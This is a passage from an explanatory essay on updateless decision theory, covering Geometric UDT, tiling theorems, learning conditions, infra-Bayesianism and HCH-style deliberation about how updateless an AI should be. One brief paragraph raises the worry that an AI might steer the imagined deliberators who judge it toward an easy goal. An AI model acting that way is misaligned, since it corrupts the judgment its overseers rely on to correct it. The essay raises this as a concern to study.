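If the designer instead puts both faces of the coin inside a single hypothesis, the agent averages over them as usual. Paying in a single mugging then gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. The agent is fully updateless about uncertainty inside a hypothesis, but departs from updating on uncertainty between hypotheses only when this doesn't lower the expected payoff under any of them. A designer who uses the rule therefore still has to decide which facts the agent should set aside, but does so by choosing how to divide the prior into hypotheses. Demski asked in 2024 whether the two questions might be connected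 in a way like this.

The division matters in Chicken too. If "normal predictor" and "always dares" are separate hypotheses, the updateful fallback is to yield, which is worth 1 under both. Compared with yielding, holding firm gains 2 under the first and loses 7 under the second, so Alice is not allowed to hold firm, however small *q* is. She then loses the bargaining power that made updatelessness attractive, and any normal predictor can make her yield. If a single hypothesis covers both kinds of rival, she goes back to holding firm whenever *q* is below 2/9.

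Demski had also hoped that bargaining would let an agent mostly ignore Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents that refuse muggings on Earth, because it demands too much. But an updateful agent already refuses on Earth, so when the updateful policy is the fallback, the fallback includes the lizards' reward, and a policy of paying would lose it. If Lizard World counts as a separate hypothesis, its existence is enough to exclude paying, however improbable it is, whereas a standard UDT agent would weigh its probability.

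Splitting one hypothesis into two copies can also change the outcome. Suppose two hypotheses have 12 units of value to divide between them. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 6. If the designer lists one of them as two identical hypotheses, the rule counts its gain twice, and it gets 8 units while the other gets 4. Demski suggests weighting the hypotheses by probability, which can be done by raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. The split then makes no difference, because the two copies share the weight of the original.

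Directly opposed hypotheses cause more serious trouble, as Demski acknowledges. Suppose the agent in the two muggings also considers two hypotheses about a statue, one on which painting it red is good and another on which painting it red is exactly as bad. Nothing the agent does to the statue can improve on the fallback under both, so the gain under at least one is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Paying in both muggings scores 9,900 × 9,900 × 0 × 0, the same as refusing, so the rule ranks the two equally even though paying would harm no one. One could repair this case by leaving out hypotheses under which no allowed policy gains anything.

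That repair fails if the agent considers so many hypotheses that every set of values has an exact opposite among them. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. No policy change can then be an improvement under all the hypotheses, so the agent is left with the updateful fallback. He suggests that the agent might instead look for improvements under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen by its designers to be very likely to include human values, but he doesn't explain how to choose it. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page that Demski edited in May 2026, lists nothing later than Geometric UDT.

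## Testing whether a chosen rule is stable and can learn

Geometric UDT, open-minded updatelessness and policy selection each give an answer to how updateless an agent should be. Two formal tests can help a designer judge such answers. One checks whether an agent that follows the rule would want to replace it, and the other checks whether the agent would eventually act on what it has learned.

### Whether an agent would keep its rule

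A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them never wants to change them, either in itself or in a successor it builds. The name comes from a tile repeating across a plane. In the ten-part series *UDT1.01*, Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, argues that tiling matters in practice because developers waste their work on an AI's decision procedure if the AI will predictably rewrite it as soon as it can.

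Updateful agents fail this test in counterfactual mugging. Before the coin toss, they would rewire themselves to pay on tails if they could. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it gains nothing by rewiring itself.

People therefore expected UDT to tile, but for a long time nobody published a proof. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski's imagined opponent argued that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so perhaps an updateless agent wouldn't keep its rule either. He thought an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance.

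### Theorems for two versions of UDT

The following March, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport presented several tiling theorems as mathematical sketches in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Earlier researchers had mostly studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, makes it hard for such an agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

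The paper treats self-modification as an act that fixes how the agent will respond to some other observation. Each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. Replacing every self-modifying act with its counterpart and writing the fixed responses directly into the policy gives the *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification.

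The theorem for UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, needs one assumption, *Policy Fairness*:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_P[U | π₁] = E_P[U | π₂].

In other words, an agent's payoff depends only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. UDT1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because the effective policy is worth exactly as much. In the mugging, both "rewire yourself and pay" and "just pay" are worth $4,950. The theorem still allows the agent to modify itself when it is indifferent.

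The paper treats this result as unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent settles everything in a single computation, so it has no later decision-maker to trust. Realistic agents reason afresh when a situation arises, and their builders can't foresee exactly what they will do. A good tiling theorem should therefore allow an agent to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, a requirement the paper calls the *Vingean principle*.

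UDT1, which chooses one response at a time, looks more promising in this respect, but it doesn't always tile. In the earlier example, an experimenter offers $10 or $20 and pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on the other face of the coin. If a UDT1 agent is 90% sure that it would choose $10 on the other face, it values choosing $10 at $9 and choosing $20 at $2. Rewiring itself to take $20 on both faces would be worth $20, so it would rather do that.

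An assumption called *Policy Coordination* excludes such traps. It requires that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Together with Policy Fairness, this implies that UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. But the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

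The most informative theorem replaces these assumptions with five others:

| Assumption | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying act fixes exactly one other response and can't set off further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying act is worth what its harmless twin would be worth if the agent were going to give the fixed response anyway |
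| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, chosen singly, also belongs to the best pair of responses |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects its choice of the best response to achieve at least the best available value, even if it doesn't know which response that will be |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent knows that it follows UDT1, but needn't know what it will do |

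The proof compares fixing a later response with leaving the later self to choose. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that fixing the response is worth no more than the best pair of responses. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects to do at least that well if its later self gives the response from the best pair. The other two assumptions about the agent's reasoning imply that its later self will give that response. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by fixing the response, and it reaches this conclusion without predicting what its later self will do.

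Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a lot. Faith in Joint Argmax is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent must also reason about its own expectations, which can lead to contradiction without special care. They hope to loosen the limit on self-modification but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never finish observing the effects of a permanent change to its behaviour.

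Fine-Grained Fairness may also be false in cases that matter. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay argued that an early decision to bind a successor may correlate with different things than the successor's own decision would. A person programming an AI might decide much as other evolved creatures do, while the AI, deciding a thousand years later on a computer the size of Jupiter, might decide as other superintelligences do. Suppose that contributing to a common project costs 10 units and that the AI gains 2 for every other agent that contributes. If three others decide as the person does, contributing is worth 6 − 10 = −4 units to her. If eight others decide as the AI does, contributing is worth 16 − 10 = 6 units to it. The AI would contribute, but the person would prefer to program it not to, although both use the same rule and prior.

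Demski answered that tiling always depends on assumptions, so one should ask when a theory tiles rather than whether it does. He would count it as a success if UDT still chose a sensible successor where the assumptions fail. The commenter agreed that assuming the correlations are the same would probably defeat his counterexample, but wouldn't want to assume this for practical purposes.

Tiling theorems for UDT have been proved since Demski wrote his essay, but they don't remove his worry about broad priors. The lizards who reward agents for refusing Omega on Earth care only about behaviour, so they satisfy Policy Fairness. A UDT1.1 agent that gives Lizard World half its prior probability may refuse Omega for the rest of its life and see no reason to change its rule.

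### Decision theories that recommend themselves

A related test in philosophy is whether a decision theory is self-recommending, in the sense Meacham took from Skyrms. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test and argues that this counts against them. Passing is much weaker evidence for a theory, since a theory that permits every act also permits choosing itself.

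A 2025 lecture handout from the University of Oxford sets out the test for an agent that doesn't know which decision problem it will face. The agent might be unsure both who will win a match and what odds a bookmaker will offer. A *picking strategy* selects an option in each problem, and its utility is the utility of the option it picks. A theory is *strongly self-recommending* if it permits every picking strategy whose picks all accord with the theory.

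This works better for bets than for Omega's problem. If Omega's coin lands heads, the agent makes no choice, but its winnings depend on what it would have chosen on tails, so we have to assign utilities to whole strategies, as in the tiling theorems. The result also depends on which problems the agent expects to face. For example, an agent would favor a rule of always refusing Omega if it put the chance of meeting No-mega, who rewards refusal, above about one third.

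### Two conditions for learning

An updateless agent can learn a good deal without changing its rule. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which every possible bias of Omega's coin is equally likely and the agent sees some practice tosses first. After *k* heads in *n* practice tosses, the probability of heads on the real toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 100 practice tosses that all land tails, it is 1/102, just below the 1/101 that paying requires. The agent should refuse if Omega predicts what it would do after seeing that same evidence, and pay if Omega averages over everything it might have seen, as with a report from someone who has glimpsed the coin. In both versions the agent uses the evidence exactly as much as Omega does in its forecast.

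The trouble comes when a prior contains imaginary worlds whose inhabitants never take the agent's evidence into account. Demski's essay proposes two conditions to exclude this. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, P_n its probabilities after updating on its first *n* observations, and π_n the policy that is best by P_n. *Learning-UDT* requires that

for every *n* there is a time T_n such that, at every *t* > T_n, the agent performs π_n(o_t).

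The agent may ignore a piece of evidence for a while, but in the end its acts must be right both by its original prior and by every later set of beliefs. *Eventual Learning* requires that

at every time *t* the agent performs π_f(t)(o_t), where f(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit.

Here the agent is updateless at every moment, but the prior it uses moves forward, so it eventually takes account of any given fact.

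The two conditions give different results when Omega demands payment every week because of a single coin toss. Judged by its original prior, the agent should pay every week, but judged by any beliefs that include the result of the toss, it should refuse every week. No agent can do both, so none can satisfy Learning-UDT in this problem. Learning-UDT is best read as a restriction on priors, because an agent can follow UDT and still learn only if its prior limits how long its actions in one possible world can keep affecting another.

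An agent can satisfy Eventual Learning here, but it eventually stops paying. Suppose its prior lags a year behind its evidence, so that f(*t*) is 0 for the first 52 weeks and *t* − 52 after that. It pays $5,200 over the first year. In week 53 its prior includes what it learned in week 1, that the coin landed tails, so it refuses from then on. With f(*t*) = *t*, the agent would be fully updateful and would refuse from the start. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent with the one-year lag would never stop paying, because its prior would never include the current toss. Demski wants learning to be slow enough that an agent that meets Omega repeatedly, with independent coins, ends up paying.

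Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. He uses it mainly to show that UDT can prevent the learning that its usual applications assume. His imagined opponent objects to both ways of securing such learning. An agent that updates has an incentive to modify itself, and an agent whose prior excludes endless dependence between worlds may be deluded, unless something in reality also excludes that dependence. Demski concedes, at least for the moment, that nothing in reality rules out the weekly demands or Lizard World.

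### Which predictor problems an agent can learn

Learning theorists often assume that there are no *traps*, mistakes from which an agent can't recover, although this is also false of the real world. If one of two unmarked doors leads to a fatal drop, no method of learning by trial can be safe, so theorists who want to compare methods leave such cases out. Demski suggests studying UDT under a similar simplifying assumption, that worlds can depend on one another only to a limited extent. He suspects that a bounded agent might satisfy this assumption automatically, because it can believe in only finitely many correlations between worlds at a time.

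Some restriction is unavoidable. In learning theory, a set of environments is *learnable* if a single method eventually does well in every one of them. *UDT1.01* explains that the set of all predictor problems isn't learnable, because for any policy, some possible predictor rewards exactly that policy and punishes any deviation from it, even in situations that never come up. In a game of three rounds, with two possible acts in each round and two possible observations between rounds, the agent may have to act in seven situations (one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second), so it has 2^7 = 128 policies. An agent that could replay the game, learning only whether it had won, might fail 127 times before winning.

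Vanessa Kosoy and Appel have looked for manageable classes of problem using *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe the whole world. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy explained that an agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent, so it can't include itself in any of them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows. She said this "basically solves all the paradoxes", including counterfactual mugging.

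A recent version of her decision rule shows how. It measures each result of the mugging as a loss compared with winning $10,000. Being paid on heads is no loss, going unpaid on heads or refusing to pay on tails is a loss of $10,000, and paying on tails is a loss of $10,100. The agent assumes the worse forecast by Omega, not necessarily a correct one, but counts no loss for outcomes in which it would have acted against the policy it is considering.

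| Policy | Expected loss if Omega expects payment | Expected loss if Omega expects refusal | Worse case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $5,050 | $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Under the policy of paying, for example, the outcome "expected to refuse, and refuses on tails" contradicts the policy and counts as no loss, leaving only an expected loss of $5,000 from heads. The agent pays because paying has the smaller worst-case loss, $5,050. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspected that an earlier form of this device was just evidential decision theory with the predictor's mistakes ruled out. The reply was that the two agree in Newcomb's problem, where a closed box holds $1 million only if the predictor expects the agent not to take the other box, but differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential decision theorist refuses to pay.

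Kosoy's theorem says when the rule finds the policy that functional decision theory would choose. Let μ_π be the probabilities of outcomes for an agent that follows π. The problem must have a best policy π* such that

if behaviour under μ_π is certain to be consistent with π*, then π is also a best policy.

If this holds, there is some number N such that the infra-Bayesian rule agrees with functional decision theory whenever the agent plays the problem at least N times in a row. She calls such problems "stable", a sense of the word unrelated to tiling. The condition means that no inferior policy can always appear to be the best one.

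Counterfactual mugging meets the condition, because an agent that would refuse to pay reveals this whenever the coin lands tails. A version of Meacham's case with two transparent boxes fails the condition if the predictor is perfect and fills the second box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the second one full always finds it empty. The best kind of agent would also take both boxes if the second were empty, so the worse agent never does anything that the best one wouldn't do in the same situation. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the two agents act differently when it is full, and the theorem applies given enough repetitions. Kosoy doesn't consider this requirement a serious drawback, because an agent needs repetition to learn anything.

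The theorem's standard is the policy that was best beforehand, so it gives an agent no reason to stop paying Omega every week over a single coin toss. Kosoy agrees with Demski that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. She thinks it should be updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones. She believes her criterion for successful learning implies something like Eventual Learning, but she hasn't proved it.

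Appel limits how much other worlds can influence an agent's choices. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, he separates an act's ordinary effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other branches, which both work through predictions. He adds a correction for an early self's belief that its later self will undervalue early commitments. If such considerations rarely matter, an agent can cap their total influence.

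Lizard World shows how a budget limits refusals. Suppose the lizards have a prior probability of one half and a single reward of $1 million to give. Each refusal on Earth may raise the agent's chance of getting it, but these increases can't add up to more than 1. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 each time, so a refusal is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the reward by more than 0.00495. At most 202 refusals can do that, so an agent that keeps meeting Omega, with a new coin each time, will pay in all but at most 202 cases.

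But this limit would not apply to lizards who offered a separate reward for every refusal. It also doesn't apply when Omega keeps using one coin toss, because each weekly payment on tails would have earned a different $10,000 on heads. The agent stops only if the total influence between the two worlds is limited, not just the influence on any single reward. That is a substantial assumption about which worlds are possible, and nobody has shown that the actual world satisfies it.

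### Where the tests conflict

The agent with the year's delay learns, but it isn't stable. Suppose, as before, that a dollar next week is worth 0.999 of a dollar this week. Judged before the toss, paying for 52 weeks and then stopping is worth about $251,000, while paying forever is worth $4.95 million. The agent would therefore pay up to about $4.7 million before the toss to bind itself never to stop. A UDT1.1 agent doesn't need to bind itself, but it fails the learning test because it never stops paying. An agent can't pass both tests in this problem, and which failure is worse depends on how much one trusts the original prior.

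Neither test shows which prior to trust. The tiling theorems compare policies using only the agent's own probabilities, and they hold whatever those probabilities are. An agent whose prior gives heads a probability of 50% will keep paying Omega, and one whose prior gives it 0.5% will keep refusing, yet both tile. Similarly, Geometric UDT can be best by its "fair" prior even when replacing it would be better by the honest prior.

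The difficulty is greatest for logical uncertainty. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor, the betting market in mathematical statements, can start with almost any beliefs, so a policy chosen from its early beliefs would be basically arbitrary. They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps, as in the mugging with practice tosses. But it isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. They sketch Sam Eisenstat's modified inductor, which treats its changes of belief as ordinary updates, and conjecture that this, with some further conditions, would lead to a better tiling theorem.

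They also hope that tiling theorems will eventually help people decide when to trust an AI. To do that, people would have to judge the AI's policy by their own probabilities. Designers who assign heads a probability of 0.5% would want to change an AI that pays Omega because it assigns heads 50%, even though the AI would not choose to change itself.

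## Asking idealized human deliberators to settle the question

An AI that would never choose to change itself may still be using a prior that its designers reject. To correct the AI, they would need to know which prior is right and how far an agent should stick to it, and nobody has convincing answers. The designers could instead leave both questions to idealized deliberation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy of describing a process that would arrive at a goal, rather than the goal, *indirect normativity*.

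*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to make this exact. Christiano's definition amounted to a program that, if run for an enormously long time, would print how good an outcome was. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results. He later worried that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition.

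Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an undated post by Christiano, extends the strategy to decision theory. Let U(*w*) be how good he would judge a world *w* to be after idealized reflection. An AI could then choose the act *a* with the highest value of

E[U(*w*) | do(*a*)].

To calculate this, the AI needs a probability for each world and an account of what it means to suppose that it does *a*. Supporters and critics of UDT disagree about both. So Christiano defines another function, U′(*a*), as how good he would judge the *act* to be after the same reflection, and has the AI maximize the expected value of U′. The deliberators then deal with priors and counterfactuals when they rate the acts. He thinks they only have to be as wise as the AI, because a consequence that the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice.

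The deliberators would still have to agree on a scale for rating the AI's choices. Suppose the AI gives probability *v* to their concluding that it should pay Omega after seeing tails. On one scale, they rate paying by its expected value before the toss if they reach that conclusion, and by its value after the toss if they don't. The expected rating of paying is then 4,950*v* − 100(1 − *v*), and refusing is rated 0, so the AI pays if *v* is above 2%. If they instead give 1 to the right act and 0 to the wrong one, the AI pays only if *v* is above 50%. An AI that thinks there is a 10% chance they would favour paying would therefore pay on the first scale and refuse on the second.

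### What a tree of people can work out

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) calls HCH the best way he knows to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgement, though he says it has plenty of problems. Suppose the person, whom he names Hugh, has a day to answer the question "How updateless should this AI be?" If Hugh asks ten copies of himself for help, each of them asks ten more, and so on, the fifth level alone has 100,000 copies working for a day each, or about 274 years of work in total.

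They would be well suited to much of the work in earlier sections. Hugh can value a policy of paying Omega by asking one copy about heads and another about tails, then averaging their answers. In the game of Chicken, he can give each of the four outcomes to a different copy and ask whether either driver would gain by changing her move alone. Either driver can raise her payoff from −6 to 1 by swerving when both dare, or from 2 to 3 by daring when both swerve. The two outcomes in which one dares and the other swerves are equilibria, since neither driver can gain by changing her move alone. A fifth copy can find the remaining equilibrium, in which each driver dares with probability 1/8.

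Choosing the prior is harder to divide up. Hugh can ask his copies to list principles for setting priors and to work out what each implies, but the answers may conflict. Suppose the lizards offer $20 million to an AI that refuses Omega on Earth, and three copies report as follows:

| Principle | Probability of Lizard World | Value of refusing | Value of paying | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
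| Give more weight to simpler worlds | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $4,945 | Refuse |
| Use the designers' present beliefs | 1 in 1,000,000 | $20 | $4,950 | Pay |
| Exclude worlds for which there is no evidence | 0 | $0 | $4,950 | Pay |

The AI should pay if Hugh goes by a vote. But if he averages the probabilities, refusing is worth about $6,673 and paying about $4,948, so it should refuse. He can ask more copies how to combine the reports, but they may disagree about that too. Eventually one of the Hughs has to make a choice himself instead of passing it to another copy.

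Deciding whether to pay at all raises the same difficulty. One copy can check that MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs implies refusing, and another can work through the game in which Omega asks for money on both faces of the coin, but someone then has to decide how much each argument matters. Since every copy is Hugh, a thousand copies who find paying absurd are not a thousand independent opinions. He could have them read the arguments in different orders, but if their verdicts varied with the order, he would learn that his judgement was unreliable without learning which verdict was right.

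People who work on such schemes often treat HCH as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. In one discussion, someone suggested that 2^100 copies of a business owner might draft a contract as well as an expert, and a critic replied that he saw no reason to expect HCH to give anything like the benefits of long thought. The criticism seems stronger for priors than for contracts. Different people can check different clauses of a contract, but finding a new way to look at an old problem may take one person months of thought, and each copy in HCH has only a day.

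HCH may not have a single answer. The commenter cousin_it pointed out under Christiano's post that its definition describes a fixed point. The copies' answers have to be the ones Hugh would give if he could consult those copies, and many sets of answers might satisfy this, some of them weird. For example, if every Hugh repeated what his copy told him, "always pay" and "never pay" would both satisfy the definition. Limiting the tree's depth and having the people at the bottom answer unaided can avoid this, though the answer may then depend on the depth.

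### Recovering a prior after years of learning

Hugh has been learning for decades and has never written down the probabilities he started with, so he can't look up the prior that UDT requires. He could do a great deal of harm by committing to the wrong prior, as in Demski's example of an AI choosing between two candidate human priors.

Hugh's ignorance doesn't matter much in Nesov's problem, since any prior that gives heads more than 1/101 recommends paying. It matters more in Chicken, where he should advise holding firm against a rival who dares if the prior probability of a rival who always dares is below 2/9, or about 22%. Suppose he would once have put it at 20%, but he has since read about several people who refused to back down, and he now remembers his old estimate as 25%. This memory error changes his advice from holding firm to yielding. For Lizard World, he would have to distinguish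 one chance in a thousand from one in a million, which nobody can do by introspection.

People's lack of self-knowledge also causes trouble elsewhere in the theory. UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own program and can treat its correlations with other agents as mathematical problems. People lack this access, and Wei Dai asks how they should reason about these correlations. In a discussion of values and reflection, a sceptic said he knew of no way to make even a weak form of updatelessness workable for people. Another participant answered that a person needn't be updateless herself. Two calculators, one on Earth and one on Mars, give the same result without communicating, and something small and legible could coordinate decisions in a similar way. Hugh could then write down an explicit prior and policy for the AI without changing his own prior. He would still have to choose what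 to write, but his copies could at least examine it.

Hugh's values, like his memory, may fit UDT poorly. Dai points out that people seem to have *indexical* values, meaning they care especially about themselves or the situation they are in. Suppose Hugh is about to be copied, and each copy can press a button that costs it $10 and gives the other $30. Beforehand, Hugh wants both to press, because each will then be $20 better off. Afterwards, a copy that cares only about itself and treats the other's choice as fixed will keep its $10. UDT avoids this conflict because it assigns utility to whole worlds.

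Vanessa Kosoy thinks a rational person should be able to settle this conflict. She argues that it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so resembles the impatience that makes people work against their later selves. That may be the right advice for Hugh before he is copied. But if he gives up his indexical values to reach a consistent verdict, people who still have those values could reasonably ask why his verdict should apply to them.

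### Facts the deliberators might regret learning

To advise the AI, Hugh's copies will have to do mathematics and think about how other agents behave. The dispute is largely about whether an agent should act on what it learns this way. Suppose Omega's game depends on the trillionth digit of pi, and a copy studying the game computes the digit and reports that it is even. If Hugh then tells the AI to keep its $100, Omega will have foreseen that decision.

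HCH has an advantage over one person thinking for a long time, because Hugh learns only what his copies tell him. He can ask them what paying is worth at even odds and have them leave the digit out of their reports, while a single thinker who had computed the digit couldn't make himself forget it. But Hugh has to decide what to exclude before he knows what it is, and Soto raised the same problem for agents that hope to learn everything and then choose which facts to use. Christiano noticed a similar tension in HCH generally, where a more guarded Hugh is more likely to protect his own interests but will also be less capable.

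If an AI can work out what HCH would say, a capable rival probably can too. In Chicken, a rival that foresees Hugh advising the AI to give way will commit to not giving way itself. So idealized deliberators can lose a commitment race even though they exist only as a definition.

The AI they are advising might also influence their deliberation. In an early discussion of Christiano's proposal, someone pointed out that the AI would be trying to control a number produced by an imagined person. If that person reasoned about what the AI would do, the AI might behave in a way that led him to pick a goal that was easy to achieve. Someone replied that the AI has no such influence if the imagined person doesn't consider its behaviour. That is harder to arrange when the question is how the AI itself should behave, though Hugh could study simplified agents and avoid modelling the AI in detail.

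According to Soto, an agent that commits after thinking about commitment races for three seconds has little idea what it may be missing. People today know much more, and they apparently haven't lost any important strategic advantage by learning it. The deliberators could therefore start with roughly what people now know. But Soto adds that this knowledge might be nothing compared with the complexities of dealings between superintelligences, so fixing a prior today could backfire badly.

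The reassurance is also fairly weak evidence, because people have had few chances to notice such a loss. Someone who has learned too much to bargain well with an excellent predictor won't find out until she meets one. Still, Soto expects that an AI with only our knowledge of game theory would find a few commitments clearly worth making, a few clearly harmful, and most uncertain. Hugh could recommend the few good ones without settling the rest.

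### Whether to obey an earlier or a later verdict

Suppose the AI's deliberators judge each act by what they know at the time. Before Omega tosses the coin, they tell the AI to pay on tails, but once they see tails, they tell it to keep the money. The AI behaves like an updateful agent if it follows their latest advice and like an updateless one if it follows the advice they gave before the toss. The instruction to do what the deliberators say is therefore incomplete until someone decides which advice counts, and that means deciding how updateless the AI should be.

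In most subjects, one would trust the verdict that came after more thought. Suppose a verdict reached in a year has a 60% chance of being right. One reached in a century has an 80% chance if the deliberation goes well, but only 30% if it goes astray, perhaps because a threat or a clever bad argument has won everyone over. If *c* is the probability of going astray, the later verdict is right with probability

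0.8(1 − *c*) + 0.3*c* = 0.8 − 0.5*c*,

so it is the better one to obey if *c* is below 40%. The deliberators at the start can only guess at *c*. Those at the end know far more, but they would probably believe the century had gone well in either case.

Idealized deliberation might not produce a single verdict to obey. The sceptic about human updatelessness also doubted that "values on reflection" is a coherent idea. He thought people's moral development depends heavily on accidents and on the order of their experiences, and that experience keeps changing the brain doing the reflecting. He didn't see why an idealized future self should overrule his present wish to keep the money in his bank account. One reply was that an AI making clever long-term plans for people has to interpret them somehow, so refusing to choose an interpretation leaves the AI using one that nobody has examined.

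A bolder reply was that updatelessness itself suggests considering all possible paths of reflection together instead of following one. If 60% of the paths end in advice to pay Omega and 40% in advice to refuse, the AI could follow the majority, but only if each path deserves equal weight. If one starting point branches into many nearly identical paths, counting them separately gives that starting point more influence. The deliberators would have to weight the paths, and they would choose the weights for much the same reasons as they would choose a prior.

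The deliberators could instead return a provisional procedure for the AI to follow until a new kind of case or a better principle comes up, with instructions for consulting them again. They could let the AI reconsider when it conceives of new possibilities, as open-minded updatelessness does, but not merely because a coin came up tails. The AI would lose something in dealings with predictors. If there is a 10% chance that a revision before Omega asks will make the AI refuse, and Omega takes this into account, the AI's policy is worth $4,455 before the toss instead of $4,950. That seems a small loss in exchange for being able to correct a serious mistake. The loss would be larger against rivals who can provoke revisions, and the deliberators would still have to agree on which reasons for revising are legitimate.

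More thought could well produce better principles for setting priors, a possibility that *Open-minded updatelessness* doesn't explore. Philosophers are still proposing new ones. Subjective Bayesians require only that a prior be coherent, while objective Bayesians also want it to be as flat as possible. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends adding norms that apply directly to the probabilities someone has after seeing evidence. An early example is Shimony's 1970 requirement that every hypothesis one takes seriously should be able to end up with a high probability.

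Such a norm would help Hugh less than he might hope. It excludes a prior that gives a serious hypothesis no chance, but it allows a prior for heads of either 0.5 or 0.005, since evidence ten thousand times more likely if the coin landed heads would raise even 0.005 to about 98%. An updateless AI would pay Omega with the first prior and refuse with the second. The norm also concerns probabilities that an updateless agent doesn't act on, so someone would have to explain why that agent should care about it. Principles designed for updateless agents might work better, and the chance of finding them is a good reason not to make the deliberators' first answer permanent.

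### Judging when an answer is right

Hugh can check a copy's arithmetic, but he has no agreed way to check a decision theory. The obvious test is to see which agents end up with the most money. *On Functional Decision Theory* opens with the standard lore among decision theorists that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. If that is right, agents that refuse to pay Omega could decide correctly and still earn less on average than agents that pay, so the test could favor the wrong theory.

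Even people who accept the test can't expect one theory to win every time. Kosoy imagines a game of Chicken against a rock with "straight" written on it. Any agent with a sane theory will swerve. Suppose an ideal theory X always produced a unique outcome, even when two X agents played each other. Their positions would be identical, so the outcome would have to be symmetric, such as tossing a shared coin to decide who goes straight. With the payoffs used earlier, each would get 2 on average. But the rock gets 3 against X, so by this measure it does better than X. This fits Kosoy's view that no prior is best everywhere.

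Dai's list of open problems includes a case in which causal decision theorists do better than UDT agents. A large population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. They play a one-off prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If 90% are UDT agents and they cooperate, they average 1.8 and the causal decision theorists average 2.8. If the UDT agents all betrayed instead, they would do worse, because everyone would get 1.

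cousin_it thought this showed only that it is a handicap to care about a large group. Dai replied that the case isn't symmetric. If 90% were causal decision theorists, everyone would betray and get 1, and the few UDT agents would gain nothing from being rare. Another commenter said that it is always an advantage when others think their choices are correlated with yours and you know that they aren't. These replies may explain the result, but a causal decision theorist in such a population has no reason to want to become a UDT agent, and Dai asks on what basis one could then call UDT a clear advance.

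The deliberators could fall back on agreement between groups. If many groups with different backgrounds and training recommended the same policy, that would count for more than one group's confidence, although people can share a mistake. The groups might also agree on what to do but not on why. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* explains the puzzling cases as "cooperating with your past self", which it regards as a consideration outside decision theory, and claims that this leaves the recommendations unchanged. A group that accepted this view and a group that accepted UDT could both tell the AI to pay. But their agreement would be less useful in unfamiliar cases. After a hundred weekly payments, for example, a person's duty to her past self might end, while UDT with a fixed prior would still recommend paying.

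### Where the experts stand

No survey seems to have asked philosophers or decision theorists whether they would pay in counterfactual mugging. The evidence about expert opinion comes mostly from individual papers and online discussions by people who chose to write about the problem because it interested them. It shows that informed people disagree, but it can't show how many are on each side.

Dai's views have become less settled over time. He began thinking in an updateless direction because of *anthropic reasoning*, which concerns what to infer from one's own existence or place among similar observers. He recalls that UDT looked like a clear advance in the early days. It seemed to solve anthropic reasoning, counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and cooperation between copies all together, and no one yet knew how long the remaining problems would stay open. In his 2023 essay on how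 puzzling decision theory had become, he wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track".

The seven entries on his list include indexical values, people's lack of access to their own programs, the mixed population of UDT agents and causal decision theorists, commitment races that depend on the order in which agents reason, and the question of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. He also thinks game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for causal decision theorists.

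Anthropic reasoning itself is also on the list. Suppose a fair coin determines whether one copy of a person wakes up (heads) or two do (tails). Each copy that wakes can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If the person cares about the copies' total winnings, always buying is worth

0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × (2 × $0.40) = $0.10.

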